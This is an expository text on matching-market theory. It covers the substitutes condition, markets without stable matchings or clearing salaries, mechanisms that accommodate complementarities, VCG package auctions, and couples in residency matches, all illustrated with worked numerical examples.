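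Cash and Oppenheimer's study of school choice compares the two kinds of question more directly, because the same people answered both. But when people's stated weights disagreed with their choices, the choices may sometimes have been wrong, since each school had seven features, supposedly more than people can compare.

When there are only a few dozen objects, asking people to rank them seems better. A ranking takes less work than a formula with interactions and can account for every combination of features. When there are thousands, people need to narrow them down, and feature weights can help them make a shortlist, which they then rank as whole objects. The shortlist should be long, because additive weights can leave out jobs that a complementarity makes attractive, just as they wrongly put the free-housing job above the well-paid nearby one.

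## The substitutes condition and what fails without it

A stable matching always exists when every employer has one post. An employer with several posts has to compare *sets* of workers, and some ways of comparing them leave a market with no stable matching. The standard way to rule this out is to assume the *substitutes condition*, under which an employer that wants a worker never drops that worker because others have become more expensive or unavailable. Kelso and Crawford introduced the condition in *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes* (1982) for firms that compete by raising salaries, and showed that it guarantees a stable outcome. Roth proved in 1984 that a version of it also guarantees a stable outcome when the terms of each job are fixed.

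### Rejections that a firm never regrets

With fixed salaries, the substitutes condition requires that if a firm would hire a worker from some pool, it would also hire that worker from any smaller pool that still includes them. Let C(S) be the firm's favourite team from the pool S. If w is in C(S), and S′ is a subset of S that contains w, then w must be in C(S′). Huang describes a violation in which a firm would hire Bob from a group of workers, but not if Ana became unavailable, which makes Ana a complement to Bob.

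Under the substitutes condition, a firm that rejects a worker would still reject them if the pool grew. Deferred acceptance depends on this. As more workers apply, the firm still doesn't want anyone it rejected earlier, so the team it holds is always its favourite from everyone who has applied. By the end, everyone who would rather work there than in the job they ended up with has applied, so the firm can't lure away a better team.

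The condition is just as important when firms make the offers. A worker who provisionally accepts an offer turns down the others. If a colleague then leaves for a better job, the firm must still want the worker who stayed. Otherwise it would withdraw the offer, and that worker would have turned down other jobs for nothing.

*Conflict and Coincidence of Interest in Job Matching* (Roth, 1985) restates the 1984 result for markets where workers can also hold several jobs. If both sides satisfy the substitutes condition and nobody is indifferent between two sets of partners, then of the stable outcomes, one is best for every firm and worst for every worker, and the reverse is true of another.

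### When salaries can rise

Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, define the substitutes condition for objects with prices, and the same definition applies to workers with salaries. Suppose A is one of a firm's most profitable teams at salaries p, and some salaries then rise, giving new salaries q. At least one of the firm's most profitable teams at q must include every member of A whose salary stayed the same.

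Kelso and Crawford's procedure is a version of deferred acceptance in which firms make the offers. Each firm starts by offering low salaries to its most profitable team. Each worker provisionally accepts the best offer and rejects the others. A firm that still wants a worker who rejected it must offer that worker slightly more. Firms cannot withdraw offers that workers have provisionally accepted, and the substitutes condition ensures that they still want to make those offers.

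Hatfield and Milgrom (2005), in *Matching with Contracts*, combined the two versions of the substitutes condition in a model where firms choose among contracts, such as "Bob at $40,000". If Bob starts asking for $45,000, the $40,000 contract is no longer available, so a rise in salary is one way the pool of contracts can shrink.

Hatfield and Milgrom also showed that workers can safely report their true preferences when workers make the offers and firms satisfy both the substitutes condition and the *law of aggregate demand*. This law means that a firm never hires fewer workers when more are available. Profit-maximising firms that treat workers as substitutes always satisfy it, but a firm with fixed salaries may not.

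Suppose firm 1 prefers worker a to b and c together, but would take b, c or both if a didn't apply. Firm 2 has one post and ranks b first, c second and a third. Worker b prefers firm 1, while a and c prefer firm 2. If everyone reports their preferences honestly, firm 2 holds c and turns a away. Worker a then applies to firm 1 and displaces b, who displaces c at firm 2. Firm 1 doesn't want c alongside a, so c is left unemployed. If c had falsely listed firm 1 first, firm 1 would have hired b and c, and firm 2 would have hired a. Both firms satisfy the substitutes condition, so the condition ensures a stable matching here but doesn't ensure that workers do best by being honest.

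### Which employers satisfy the condition

Employers with additive values always satisfy the substitutes condition. A firm that values three workers at 10, 8 and 5 hires each one whose salary is below their value, regardless of the others' salaries. If the firm has only two posts, it hires the two workers whose values exceed their salaries by the most. If the salary of one of them rises, the firm still hires the other.

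With two posts, the value of the whole group is no longer a sum, because all three workers together are worth 18 rather than 23. Additivity is sufficient for the substitutes condition but not necessary, and Gul and Stacchetti list other non-additive values that satisfy it. For example, each extra nurse may be worth less to a hospital than the last, as long as the nurses are interchangeable and their value doesn't depend on how many porters the hospital has. A firm may also add up its workers' values and subtract a supervision cost that rises at an increasing rate with the size of the team.

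Diminishing returns don't always guarantee the substitutes condition. Gul and Stacchetti credit Kelso and Crawford with an example that shows this, and part-time work provides a simple one. Suppose a firm has one week of work to fill, worth 20. Worker b can do all of it, while a and c can each do half, worth 10. If a and c cost 5 each and b costs 12, the firm hires a and c for a profit of 10. If a's salary then rises to 9, the firm does best by hiring b alone for a profit of 8, so it drops c even though c's salary hasn't changed. No two of these workers are worth more together than separately, so the condition excludes more than object complementarities. The student with a six-credit limit had the same problem with courses of different sizes.

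Whether an object complementarity violates the condition can depend on whether salaries are flexible. Suppose a firm values either of two workers alone at 1 and both together at 5. If salaries are fixed and included in these values, the firm would hire whoever applied, so it could never regret a rejection. But if the firm pays salaries on top and each worker asks for 2, it hires both for a profit of 1. If one raises their demand to 4, the firm drops both, including the worker still asking for 2. Gul and Stacchetti proved that with flexible salaries, if an extra worker never makes a team less valuable, the condition implies diminishing returns. Under that assumption, any pair worth more together than the sum of their separate values violates the condition.

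They also found an equivalent test for such firms. Whenever a firm's team isn't the most profitable one, the firm must be able to do better by hiring one person, dismissing one person or swapping one for another. Suppose a firm values two workers at 3 together and either alone at 0, and each costs 1. Hiring one loses 1 but hiring both gains 1, so a manager who considered one change at a time would hire neither.

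### A market with no stable matching

Iwase and colleagues give an example with two firms, three workers and no salaries. Firm A wants only the team of a and c. Firm B's first choice is a alone, and its second choice is b and c together. Worker a prefers firm A, c prefers firm B, and b is willing to work for B. Both a and c would rather work for either firm than have no job.

| Current jobs | What happens next |
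|---|---|
| B employs a | A hires a, who prefers A, and c, who is unemployed |
| A employs a and c | B hires c, who prefers B, and b, who is unemployed |
| B employs b and c | B replaces them with a, who is unemployed |

The third move leads back to the first row. The only other possibility is that nobody has a job, and then either firm can hire a team it wants, so no matching is stable.

Deferred acceptance fails here because the firms later want workers they have rejected. Worker a applies to A, while b and c apply to B. A rejects a because it has no use for a alone. B holds b and c until a applies there, then drops both for a. Now c applies to A, and A wants a back. If the rules let A recall a, B loses its only worker and wants b and c back, and the cycle in the table begins.

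This failure doesn't require firm B to have complementary preferences. Suppose b is out of the market and B has only one post, for which it ranks a first and c second. If B employs a, A can attract both a and c. If A employs both, B can attract c. If B employs c, it would rather have a, who is now unemployed. A's wish for a pair is therefore enough to leave the market without a stable matching.

### A market with no clearing salaries

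Flexible salaries don't always solve the problem. Suppose firm 1 values two workers at 3 together and either alone at 0. Firm 2 values either worker at 2 and needs only one. The workers care only about pay.

Total value is highest, at 3, when firm 1 hires both workers. Firm 2 would want either worker at a salary below 2, so firm 1 would have to pay them at least 4 in total, but it won't pay more than 3.

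Firm 2 can't keep a worker at a stable salary either. The other worker is unemployed and would take any positive salary, so firm 2 could replace its worker with a cheaper one unless it already paid nothing. But if it paid nothing, firm 1 could hire both workers for a small salary each. The market can go round in circles like this:

1. Firm 2 employs the second worker at 1.6. The first worker, who is unemployed, offers to do the job for 0.5, and firm 2 accepts.
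2. Firm 1 hires both workers at 1 each, which gives them both a raise and leaves firm 1 with a profit of 1.
3. Firm 2 hires the second worker away at 1.6. Firm 1 has no use for the first worker alone and lets them go.

The last move breaks Kelso and Crawford's procedure. One worker has become too expensive, so Firm 1 wants to withdraw its offer to the other, who has accepted it and whose salary hasn't changed.

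### Why no weaker condition can guarantee stability

In both examples, the other employer needed only one worker. Gul and Stacchetti proved a more general result. If a buyer violates the substitutes condition and an extra object never makes that buyer worse off, then there is some group of other buyers, each wanting only one object, such that no prices clear the market. Economists call this a *maximal-domain theorem*. Clearing prices always exist if every buyer satisfies the condition, but allowing even one other kind of preference removes that guarantee.

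Yang (2015) showed in *On the Maximal Domain Theorem* that a claim in Gul and Stacchetti's proof was false. The theorem was still correct, and Yang gave a new proof and a stronger result. For any buyer who violates the condition, a single rival who satisfies it can be enough to rule out clearing prices. Firm 2 is such a rival in the market where firm 1 values the pair at 3. The journal that had published the theorem also published the correction, as Yang's *On the maximal domain theorem* (2017).

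Hatfield and Milgrom made a similar claim for markets with contracts. They wrote that if one hospital violates the condition, the doctors and the other hospitals can have preferences that leave no stable allocation, even if each of those hospitals wants only one doctor. This is true in markets with at least two hospitals where each doctor and hospital can agree on only one set of terms. It isn't true in general. Hatfield and Kojima (2008), in a comment also titled *Matching with Contracts*, showed that only a weaker condition is necessary.

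The substitutes condition can fail when a hospital can use the same doctor in two roles. Suppose a hospital's first choice is Lena for surgery and Tom for research, followed by Lena alone for surgery, Lena alone for research, and Tom alone for research. If Lena and Tom both offer only research, the hospital hires Lena and rejects Tom. If Lena also offers surgery, the hospital hires her for surgery and Tom for research. This violates the substitutes condition because Lena's additional offer leads the hospital to accept an offer from Tom that it would otherwise reject.

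This violation does no harm when doctors make the offers one at a time. Lena first offers whichever she prefers, surgery or research, and the hospital accepts. She never has to make a second offer to this hospital, so the hospital never regrets rejecting Tom.

Some participants also care about matches they aren't part of. For example, a firm may care whom its rival hires. Pycia and Yenmez, in *Matching with Externalities*, extend the substitutes condition to these markets. They prove that the extended condition guarantees a stable matching and is necessary in the same maximal-domain sense.

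### Markets where complementarities do no harm

These theorems prove that a preference which violates the substitutes condition would destroy stability in at least one market. Whether it does so in a particular market depends on everyone else in that market.

A stronger complementarity can make market-clearing salaries possible. Suppose firm 1 values the two workers at 5 together instead of 3, and still values each at 0 alone. Salaries of 2 each now clear the market, because firm 1 makes a profit of 1 and firm 2 would gain nothing by hiring either worker. In this market, such salaries exist if firm 1 values the pair at 4 or more, but not if it values the pair at any positive amount below 4.

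In the example without salaries, a stable matching would exist if worker c preferred firm A to firm B. Firm A could then hire a and c, who would both have their first choice, and B couldn't attract either of them. Both firms would still have the same complementarities.

Whether a stable matching exists can also depend on the number of participants. In Huang's three-firm market, firm 1 wants workers 1 and 2, firm 2 wants workers 2 and 3, and firm 3 wants workers 3 and 1. No firm will hire any other set of workers, and each worker prefers the firm with their own number. If firm 1 hires its pair, worker 2 would rather join firm 2, and worker 3, who is unemployed, would join too. Whichever firm hires its pair loses a worker in the same way, so no matching is stable.

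With four firms and four workers in the same pattern, firm 1 can hire workers 1 and 2 while firm 3 hires workers 3 and 4. Worker 2 would rather join firm 2, but firm 2 also needs worker 3, who is already at their favourite firm. Worker 4 has the same problem with firm 4, so this matching is stable. With five firms and five workers, at least one worker is always unemployed, and there is again no stable matching.

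Yang's counterexample to the original proof is also a market with a complementarity and clearing prices. In terms of firms and workers, firm 1 values workers a and c at 3 each but at 7 together. It values b at 5, and b adds nothing to a team of a and c. Firm 2 values a, c or both at 10 and has no use for b. Firm 3 has the same values as firm 2, except that it values b alone at 9. Salaries of 2 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c clear this market. Firm 1 hires b for a profit of 4, because a and c together would bring a profit of only 3. Of the other two firms, one hires a and the other hires c, each for a profit of 8. The market clears despite the complementarity because these firms value a and c so highly that firm 1 is better off with b.

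A stable matching may leave many workers unemployed. In another example from Iwase and colleagues, three firms each want one particular team of three from a pool of five workers, and no matching is stable. If one firm also becomes willing to hire a certain worker alone, and that firm and worker are each other's first choice, a stable matching exists. But it leaves the other two firms with no staff and the other four workers unemployed.

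A clearinghouse that accepts any preferences over teams therefore can't guarantee a stable matching every year, although it may find one in most years. Nor can one that lets couples apply together, even when every hospital satisfies the substitutes condition. To offer a guarantee, a clearinghouse has to restrict the preferences that participants can report or settle for something weaker than exact stability. In markets with prices, according to *Walrasian equilibrium in large quasi linear markets*, a large enough number of participants can ensure that clearing prices exist without Gul and Stacchetti's limits on preferences.

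## Hiring and trading mechanisms that allow complementarities

Gul and Stacchetti's theorem concerns a market in which one buyer violates the substitutes condition and the others satisfy it. Rostek and Yoder (2020), in *Matching with Complementary Contracts*, point out that such theorems don't settle what happens when the other participants also have complementary preferences. Several patterns of complementary preferences guarantee a stable outcome. Mechanisms for large markets can also aim for approximate stability, and a seller who accepts money can let people bid on whole packages.

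### Teams that share their output

Suppose the members of a team split what they produce and care only about their own share. Pycia (2012), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, showed that stability then requires a split that produces *pairwise alignment*, meaning that any two members who both belong to two possible teams rank those teams in the same order. The firm counts as a member, so if it would rather hire Ana alone than Ana with Bob, Ana must also prefer to work there without Bob.

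An earlier version of the paper, Pycia (2010), gives an example with two firms and two workers. Firm G produces 1 with either worker and 43 with both, so the workers are strong complements at that firm. The table compares equal sharing with Pycia's version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, in which members' shares are proportional to the utility each would get from the team's whole output.

| Team | Output | Equal shares | Kalai–Smorodinsky shares |
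|---|---|---|---|
| F and worker 1 | 27 | 13.5 each | F 13.1, worker 1 13.9 |
| F and worker 2 | 25 | 12.5 each | F 13.9, worker 2 11.1 |
| F and both workers | 27 | 9.0 each | F 9.4, worker 1 10.0, worker 2 7.5 |
| G and both workers | 43 | 14.3 each | G 18.6, worker 1 13.0, worker 2 11.4 |

Under equal sharing, G hires both workers and nobody can do better. Members of the team with the highest output per member can't get more in any other team, so nobody will leave it. Setting that team aside and repeating the search among the remaining people leads to a stable matching, however strong the complementarities are.

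Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, no matching is stable. Worker 1 leaves G for F, F replaces worker 1 with worker 2, and then worker 2 goes back to G together with worker 1. Yet no two members in this table disagree about any two teams, so alignment in a single market is not enough to guarantee stability. The rule fails because it produces disagreements at other levels of output. If F produced 39 with both workers instead of 27, F would prefer the larger team (14.2 against 13.1), but worker 1 would prefer to be there alone (13.9 against 13.4). Pycia proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a sharing rule guarantees a stable matching at all levels of output exactly when it produces alignment at all of them.

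Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the members' utilities, also meets this condition, but it can lower total output. In the example, it gives worker 1 a share of 6.7 at F and a smaller share in G's team of three. Worker 1 therefore joins F, worker 2 has no job, and total output is 28 instead of 43. G and worker 2 would gain by offering worker 1 more, but they can't under the sharing rule.

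Pycia also shows that under alignment, participants who act strategically still reach a stable matching through deferred acceptance and many similar procedures. Under the substitutes condition, one worker's retirement benefits the others, but complementarities can reverse this. If worker 2 retired, worker 1's equal share would fall from 14.3 to 13.5.

Alignment is plausible for partnerships that divide their profits. It is much less plausible for firms that pay wages, because a firm prefers the cheaper of two equally good teams, while the workers prefer to be in the better-paid one.

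### Letting firms repeat a proposal

Iwase and colleagues allow firms and workers to disagree in this way. Their procedure, deferred acceptance with repeated proposals, requires two conditions:

- Each firm has an *anchor worker*, who belongs to every team that the firm could hire. For example, a restaurant might never open without its head chef.
- There is one common ranking of all the possible teams at all the firms, and every worker's own preferences agree with it. This holds if each team pays all its members the same wage and workers care only about pay.

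Firms can rank their own teams in any order. The procedure works like this:

1. A firm proposes its favourite team among those it can still propose.
2. If everyone in the team prefers it to their current position, the team forms. Any other firm that loses a worker releases the rest of its team.
3. If anyone refuses, the firm moves on to its next choice. It can repeat the proposal once everyone who refused has since lost their job.

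To see why the procedure stops, we can give each firm a score for its team's place in the common ranking, with 1 for the worst team and 0 for a firm with no staff, and list the scores from highest to lowest. Suppose the list is 4, 2, 0, and the firm with no staff takes a worker from the firm that scores 2. The worker must prefer the new team, so it scores at least 3, and the list becomes 4, 3, 0 or better. Read as a number, the list rises from 420 to at least 430. It also rises when a firm replaces its own team, because the firm's anchor worker has to prefer the new one. Since the number rises with every step and there are finitely many possible lists, the procedure has to end.

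The argument needs both a common ranking and an anchor worker at every firm. In the earlier market with two firms and three workers, firm A wants a and c together, and firm B prefers a alone to b and c together. A common ranking exists, with b and c at B on top, a and c at A in the middle, and a alone at B last. But B has no anchor worker, so it can drop its top-ranked team for its bottom-ranked one, and the market cycles. In the earlier market where three firms each want one team of three, every firm has an anchor, but the workers' preferences form a cycle, so no common ranking is consistent with them.

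Iwase and colleagues call the anchor condition mild because an analyst can always add an imaginary worker to all of a firm's teams, but doing so changes the market. An imaginary worker at B who followed the common ranking would refuse to swap b and c for a. The matching would then count as stable, even though the real firm B would still drop b and c.

The conditions fit some transport problems better. In simulations by Iwase and colleagues, vehicles take the place of firms, and each needs a sequence of intersections at particular times. The departure slot is the anchor, and the number of pedestrians along a route provides the common ranking. With up to 100 vehicles on a small grid of streets, the procedure always found a stable assignment. Without repeated proposals, the assignments were unstable, and the number of possible deviations grew with the traffic. The procedure can be slow when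 firms have very many possible teams. Iwase and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether participants could gain by lying.

### Contracts that nobody treats as substitutes

Rostek and Yoder study markets in which contracts are complements for everyone, meaning that nobody drops a contract because new ones become available or because other people sign more of them. They prove that without money, such a market has exactly one stable outcome. The procedure for finding it starts with every possible contract. In each round, everyone crosses out the contracts they wouldn't sign even if all the other remaining contracts were signed, until nobody crosses anything out. Every round except the last removes at least one contract, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of contracts.

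Suppose a phone maker needs licences for patents A and B, a radio maker needs B and C, and the owner of C refuses to license it. Starting from a list of all four licences, the owner of C crosses out the licence for C. The radio maker then crosses out its licence for B, which is useless without C, while the phone maker keeps A and B. No one later wants back a contract they crossed out, because when contracts are complements, one that isn't worth signing alongside many others isn't worth signing alongside fewer. Deferred acceptance relies on the opposite property, that a contract rejected when few are available is still rejected when more are.

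The stable outcome can be worse for everyone than another possible outcome. Suppose a supplier will sell a shop a popular toy only together with an unpopular one. The shop would rather have both than neither, but most wants the popular toy alone. It crosses out the unpopular toy, and the supplier then crosses out the popular one, so they lose a deal that the shop and the supplier would both have preferred to no trade. The shop could have saved the deal by falsely claiming to want both toys, so reporting preferences truthfully isn't always the best strategy. Putting both toys in one contract would also have saved the deal.

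With payments, stable outcomes still exist if the agreements are complements, and every stable outcome includes the same agreements. In one of Rostek and Yoder's examples, three firms each own a patent that would lower a fourth firm's costs. One of them sells a licence, although the four firms' total profits would be highest with no licences. The seller gains from the deal and doesn't bear the other two patent owners' losses.

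These results don't apply to ordinary hiring. A worker who can take only one job has to treat job offers as substitutes, even if every firm treats workers as complements. Huang deals with this case by restricting which teams firms want. In the earlier market, where firm 1 wants workers 1 and 2, firm 2 wants workers 2 and 3, and firm 3 wants workers 3 and 1, there is no stable matching. If firm 3 instead needs all three workers, a stable matching exists, even though firm 3's complementarity now involves more people. Every team then includes worker 2, so the matching in which worker 2's favourite firm hires its team is stable. No other firm can operate without worker 2, who has no reason to leave. This works however the workers rank the three firms, as long as they prefer all these jobs to unemployment.

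Huang's general condition concerns circles that run from a worker to a team, then to another worker in that team, and so on back to the start. Every circle with an odd number of teams must include a team that contains at least three of the circle's workers. The original three-firm market violates this condition because it has a circle of three pairs. If the condition holds and firms never drop a worker because others become available, a stable matching exists whatever the workers prefer. The proof begins with an imaginary market in which workers can divide their time between firms. A stable matching always exists in that market, and the condition ensures that it can be turned into a stable matching in which no worker's time is divided.

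A computer can check this condition quickly from a list of the teams that firms would accept, but a clearinghouse can't make firms satisfy it. Having only two firms can also help. Huang (2025) shows in *Matching to two sides* that a stable matching always exists when two rival organisations, such as political parties, recruit from the same pool of people and neither ever wants to replace one recruit with another. This guarantee does not extend to three rivals, as the three-firm market shows.

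### Prices for complementary objects

Markets can clear with other patterns of complementarity when prices can adjust. In 2006, Ning Sun and Zaifu Yang proved that market-clearing prices exist if goods fall into two groups, with substitutes within each group and complements across them. Surgeons and anaesthetists might be two such groups. A clinic can replace one surgeon with another, and it wants more anaesthetists when surgeons become cheaper.

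The result works by counting one of the groups in reverse, for example by recording the anaesthetists a clinic does not hire. When surgeons become cheaper, the clinic hires more of them and leaves fewer anaesthetists unhired, so surgeons and unhired anaesthetists behave like substitutes. Sun and Yang later described an auction that finds the prices by raising them in one group and lowering them in the other.

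The same two groups must suit every buyer. In the earlier example, where no salaries clear the market, firm 1 values two workers at 3 together and at 0 separately, while firm 2 values either worker at 2 and needs only one. The workers are complements for firm 1 and substitutes for firm 2, so no grouping suits both firms.

Elizabeth Baldwin and Paul Klemperer published a more general test in 2019, based on how a buyer's demand changes when prices move slightly. In this market, firm 1 may go from hiring nobody to hiring both workers, written (1, 1). Firm 2 may swap one worker for the other, written (1, −1). The set of changes that buyers can make is their *demand type*. With two workers, a demand type guarantees clearing prices exactly when any two changes in different directions have a determinant of 1 or −1. Here the determinant is 1 × (−1) − 1 × 1 = −2, so there is no guarantee.

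This test detects allocations that would require firms to make half a change. Hiring only the first worker, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), but a firm can't hire half a pair. If some firms instead want the pair and each of the others wants one particular worker, the possible changes are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every determinant is 1 or −1. Clearing salaries always exist in such a market, despite the complementarity. With three workers, three firms that each want a different pair give a determinant of 2, so the market fails the corresponding test.

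### Markets with many participants

When there are several firms of each kind, half of them can change whom they hire while the rest do not, which has the same effect as every firm making half the change. Suppose we duplicate every firm and worker in the market that had no clearing salaries. Salaries of 1.5 now clear it. The two firms that need only one worker hire one worker of each kind between them. One of the two firms that want a pair hires the remaining two workers and makes no profit, and the other hires nobody, which also gives it zero profit.

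At these salaries, one of the six workers is left over with three copies, and one of 202 with 101 copies. The share left over approaches zero as the number of copies grows, which illustrates the earlier result about large markets with prices in Azevedo, Weyl and White's *Walrasian equilibrium in large, quasilinear markets* (2013).

Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Stable Matching in Large Economies*, prove a similar result for markets with fixed salaries. An example from an earlier version, Che, Kim and Kojima (2017), has 101 type-1 workers, who prefer firm 1, and 101 type-2 workers, who prefer firm 2. Firm 1 wants to hire as many workers as it can, in equal numbers of each type. Firm 2 has 101 posts and prefers type-1 workers, but would rather hire a type-2 worker than leave a post empty.

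If there are 100 workers of each type and firm 2 has 100 posts, the matching in which each firm hires 50 of each type is stable. No matching is stable when there are 101 workers of each type and 101 posts. But if firm 1 then hires 51 of each type and firm 2 hires 50 of each, everyone has a job, and the only possible deviation is for firm 2 to fill its last post with a type-2 worker from firm 1, which hardly matters to a firm with 100 employees.

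Che and colleagues call a matching *ε-stable* if every firm wants to keep all its workers, no worker would rather be unemployed, and no firm could gain ε or more by recruiting workers who would rather work for it. For any positive ε, an ε-stable matching exists once the market is large enough, provided that firms' preferences meet two conditions. A firm's choices must change gradually as the pool of workers changes, and any mixture of two equally good choices must be just as good. In the proof, firms' choices from the pools of workers available to them determine new pools, and a fixed-point theorem shows that for some set of pools, the new pools are the same as the original ones.

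In this model, the number of firms stays the same while each one grows. The model suits a few large employers who want a balanced workforce, but its results don't establish that thousands of two-person clinics could reach a nearly stable matching. It also excludes a firm that hires nobody until it can hire a tenth of all workers at once.

Workers may still have a reason to lie about their preferences. In another example from the 2017 version, firms regard some workers as equally good, but these workers are assigned to different firms in a stable matching. A worker at firm 1 could get into firm 2 by falsely declaring firm 1 unacceptable. A different stable matching, which treats these workers equally at firm 2, removes the incentive.

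Azevedo and Hatfield (2018) show that large two-sided markets where people can sign several contracts have stable outcomes if one side treats contracts as substitutes, but may have none otherwise. Jagadeesan and Vocke (2023), in *Stability in Large Markets*, show that outcomes satisfying a weaker condition, *tree stability*, exist for all preferences. This condition only rules out deviations in which the new contracts branch out without forming a loop. Jagadeesan and Vocke argue that in a huge market, a firm that starts a chain of offers will almost never receive an offer from the same chain, so loops are unlikely to form. Because firms that know each other well could still arrange a loop, the paper also allows contracts that depend on one another. Greinecker and Vocke (2026), in *Many-to-many stable matching in large economies*, extend the existence result to markets where characteristics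 such as income vary continuously.

### Bids on packages

If participants can pay and one seller controls all the objects, the seller can accept bids on packages. Suppose an airport is selling two slots, A and B. Airline 1 values the pair at 10 and either slot alone at 0. Airline 2 wants only A and values it at 3. Airline 3 wants only B, and airline 1 expects it to bid up to 5.

If the airport sells the slots one after the other, airline 1 faces the *exposure problem*, the risk of buying part of a package and failing to get the rest at a reasonable price. It might buy A for 3 and then discover that airline 3 will pay up to 8 for B. Airline 1 must then either stop bidding and lose 3 on a useless slot, or pay 8 for B and spend 11 in total on a pair worth 10. An airline that fears this may not bid at all, even when it values the slots most. If it can instead submit a package bid of 10, it either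 gets both slots or pays nothing.

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* (VCG) chooses the combination of bids with the highest total value. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the other bidders' total value. The table shows the results for three sets of honest bids, with airline 1 always bidding 10 for the pair.

| Airline 2's bid for A | Airline 3's bid for B | Winner | Payments | Revenue |
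|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Airline 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | Airlines 2 and 3 | 2 and 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | Airlines 2 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

When the bids are 3 and 8, airline 1 would win the pair if airline 2 weren't there, and the other bidders would get a total value of 10. With airline 2 there, they get 8, so airline 2 pays 10 − 8 = 2. By the same calculation, airline 3 pays 10 − 3 = 7. A winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so no bidder acting alone can gain by lying about its value.

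When the bids are 10 and 10, the airport earns nothing, even though airline 1 offered 10 for the pair. The other airlines get a total value of 10 whether or not airline 2 bids, so airline 2 pays nothing, and the same is true of airline 3. Higher bids have reduced the revenue from 9 to 0, and the airport and airline 1 would both gain by cancelling the result and trading the pair for 5. Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom showed in 2002 that this can't happen when every bidder satisfies the substitutes condition.

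Bidders can also collude to exploit these payments. If airlines 2 and 3 value the slots at 3 and 5, they lose when they bid honestly, but if both bid 10, they win and pay nothing. A single company that wanted both slots could do the same by bidding under two names.

The outcome of a package auction can also be hard to compute. Twenty objects form 1,048,575 possible packages. Even when the seller has all the bids, choosing the best combination is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. VCG also requires repeating the calculation for each winner, with that winner's bids removed. If the seller uses a shortcut that finds only a nearly optimal combination, bidders may again gain by misreporting their values. Allowing bids on fewer packages makes the computation easier but brings back some of the exposure problem.

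Package bids suit sales better than hiring. In the market with no clearing salaries, VCG would give firm 1 both workers for a total of 2. A single seller who owned both objects could not get a better offer from firm 2. But if two workers received 1 each, either could leave for firm 2, which would pay up to 2.

| Approach | Condition | Guarantee | Computation | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing output | Team members always agree about which shared teams are better | Stable matching | Simple with a common ranking, but there may be many teams | Strategic participants still reach a stable matching in many procedures |
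| Repeated proposals | Anchor workers and a common ranking for workers | Stable matching | Always ends, but can be slow | Open question |
| Complementary contracts | Nobody treats contracts as substitutes | One stable outcome if there is no money | Fast if participants can easily choose among contracts | Overstating demand can pay |
| Restricted teams | Firms treat workers only as complements, and every odd circle has a team with three of its workers | Stable matching for any worker preferences | Fast check from a list of teams | No guarantee of honesty |
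| Two groups of goods | Substitutes within groups, complements across them | Clearing prices | Auction with rising and falling prices | A buyer who can affect prices may gain by lying |
| Large market, fixed salaries | A few large firms whose choices change gradually | Approximately stable matching | Existence proof without a fast method | Equal treatment of equivalent workers can remove reasons to lie |
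| Package bids with VCG | Money and a single seller | Highest total value | NP-hard | Honesty is best for each bidder alone, but groups can gain by lying |

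## Couples seeking two jobs and siblings seeking one school

Clearinghouses for doctors and psychologists deal with one kind of complementarity every year. When two partners both need a job, each job is worth more if the other partner gets one nearby. Similarly, parents often value a school place for one child more if their other child gets a place at the same school.

The American residency match opened in the 1950s, when almost all new doctors were men. Women made up 8% of medical graduates in 1967–68, 21% ten years later and 49% by 2008–09. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) describes how couples began to look for jobs outside the match in the 1970s. Roth argues they did so because the match gave them no way to say which pairs of jobs they wanted. The match has accepted rankings of pairs since 1983.

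### What couples ask for

The most detailed evidence on couples' lists comes from the American match for psychology internships. Kojima and colleagues studied the lists that applicants submitted from 1999 to 2007. In an average year there were 3,010 single applicants and 19 couples. Single applicants ranked between seven and eight programs on average, while couples ranked 81 pairs of programs. Each partner named only about ten programs, but the couple combined them in many ways. On the average couple's list, both programs were in the same region in 73% of the pairs.

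Some clearinghouses don't accept such lists. In the Scottish match for new doctors, each partner submitted a separate ranking, and the clearinghouse combined the two using a table of which jobs were close enough together. This is less work for couples, but they can't say how much they would sacrifice to work in the same place.

In the 2026 residency match, the 1,258 couples had a match rate of 93.0%, according to the NRMP, down from 93.2% in 2025. The 2026 rate was 93.5% for final-year students at American MD-granting schools and 79.8% for all active applicants. These rates can't show whether applying as a couple helps or hurts, because couples may be stronger or weaker candidates than other applicants.

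APPIC, which organises the psychology match, publishes more detail. Sixteen couples took part in the first phase in 2026 (APPIC, 2026). One couple got its first choice, eight got a pair ranked between fourth and ninth, and seven got a pair ranked between 11th and 50th. At least one partner in every couple matched. These results are better than they look, because a pair can be well down the joint list even when both partners get programs they ranked highly. If a couple ranks every combination of its programs and both partners get their individual third choices, eight other combinations would have been at least as good for each of them, so their pair may be only ninth on the joint list.

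### One couple and no stable matching

A market with just one couple may have no stable matching. Kojima and colleagues give an example adapted from Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn. In it, Maria and William are a couple, and Sam is single. City hospital and County hospital have one post each.

- The couple wants Maria at City and William at County, and accepts nothing else.
- Sam prefers City to County, and prefers either to having no job.
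- City prefers Maria to Sam.
- County prefers Sam to William.

There are only four matchings that everyone would accept, and none of them is stable.

| Matching | Why it is unstable |
|---|---|
| Maria at City, William at County | Sam has no job, and County prefers him to William |
| Sam at City | City prefers Maria to Sam, and County has an empty post for William |
| Sam at County | Sam prefers City, which has an empty post |
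| Nobody has a job | Sam and either hospital would both gain |

Each hospital here ranks individual doctors, so both satisfy the substitutes condition. Only the couple's preferences have a complementarity. Suppose the couple would also accept a job for one partner, with Maria alone at City as its second choice and William alone at County as its third. Then the matching in which Maria works at City and Sam works at County is stable. William has no job, but County prefers Sam to him.

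Klaus and Klijn proved that a stable matching always exists if every couple's preferences are *weakly responsive*. Under this condition, each partner has a personal ranking of jobs, and the couple is better off whenever either partner moves up their own ranking. A couple that would accept two jobs in Boston or two in Los Angeles, but not one in each, violates the condition. Only one of the 167 couples in the psychology data satisfied it. A clearinghouse that accepted only weakly responsive lists would therefore be of little use to couples.

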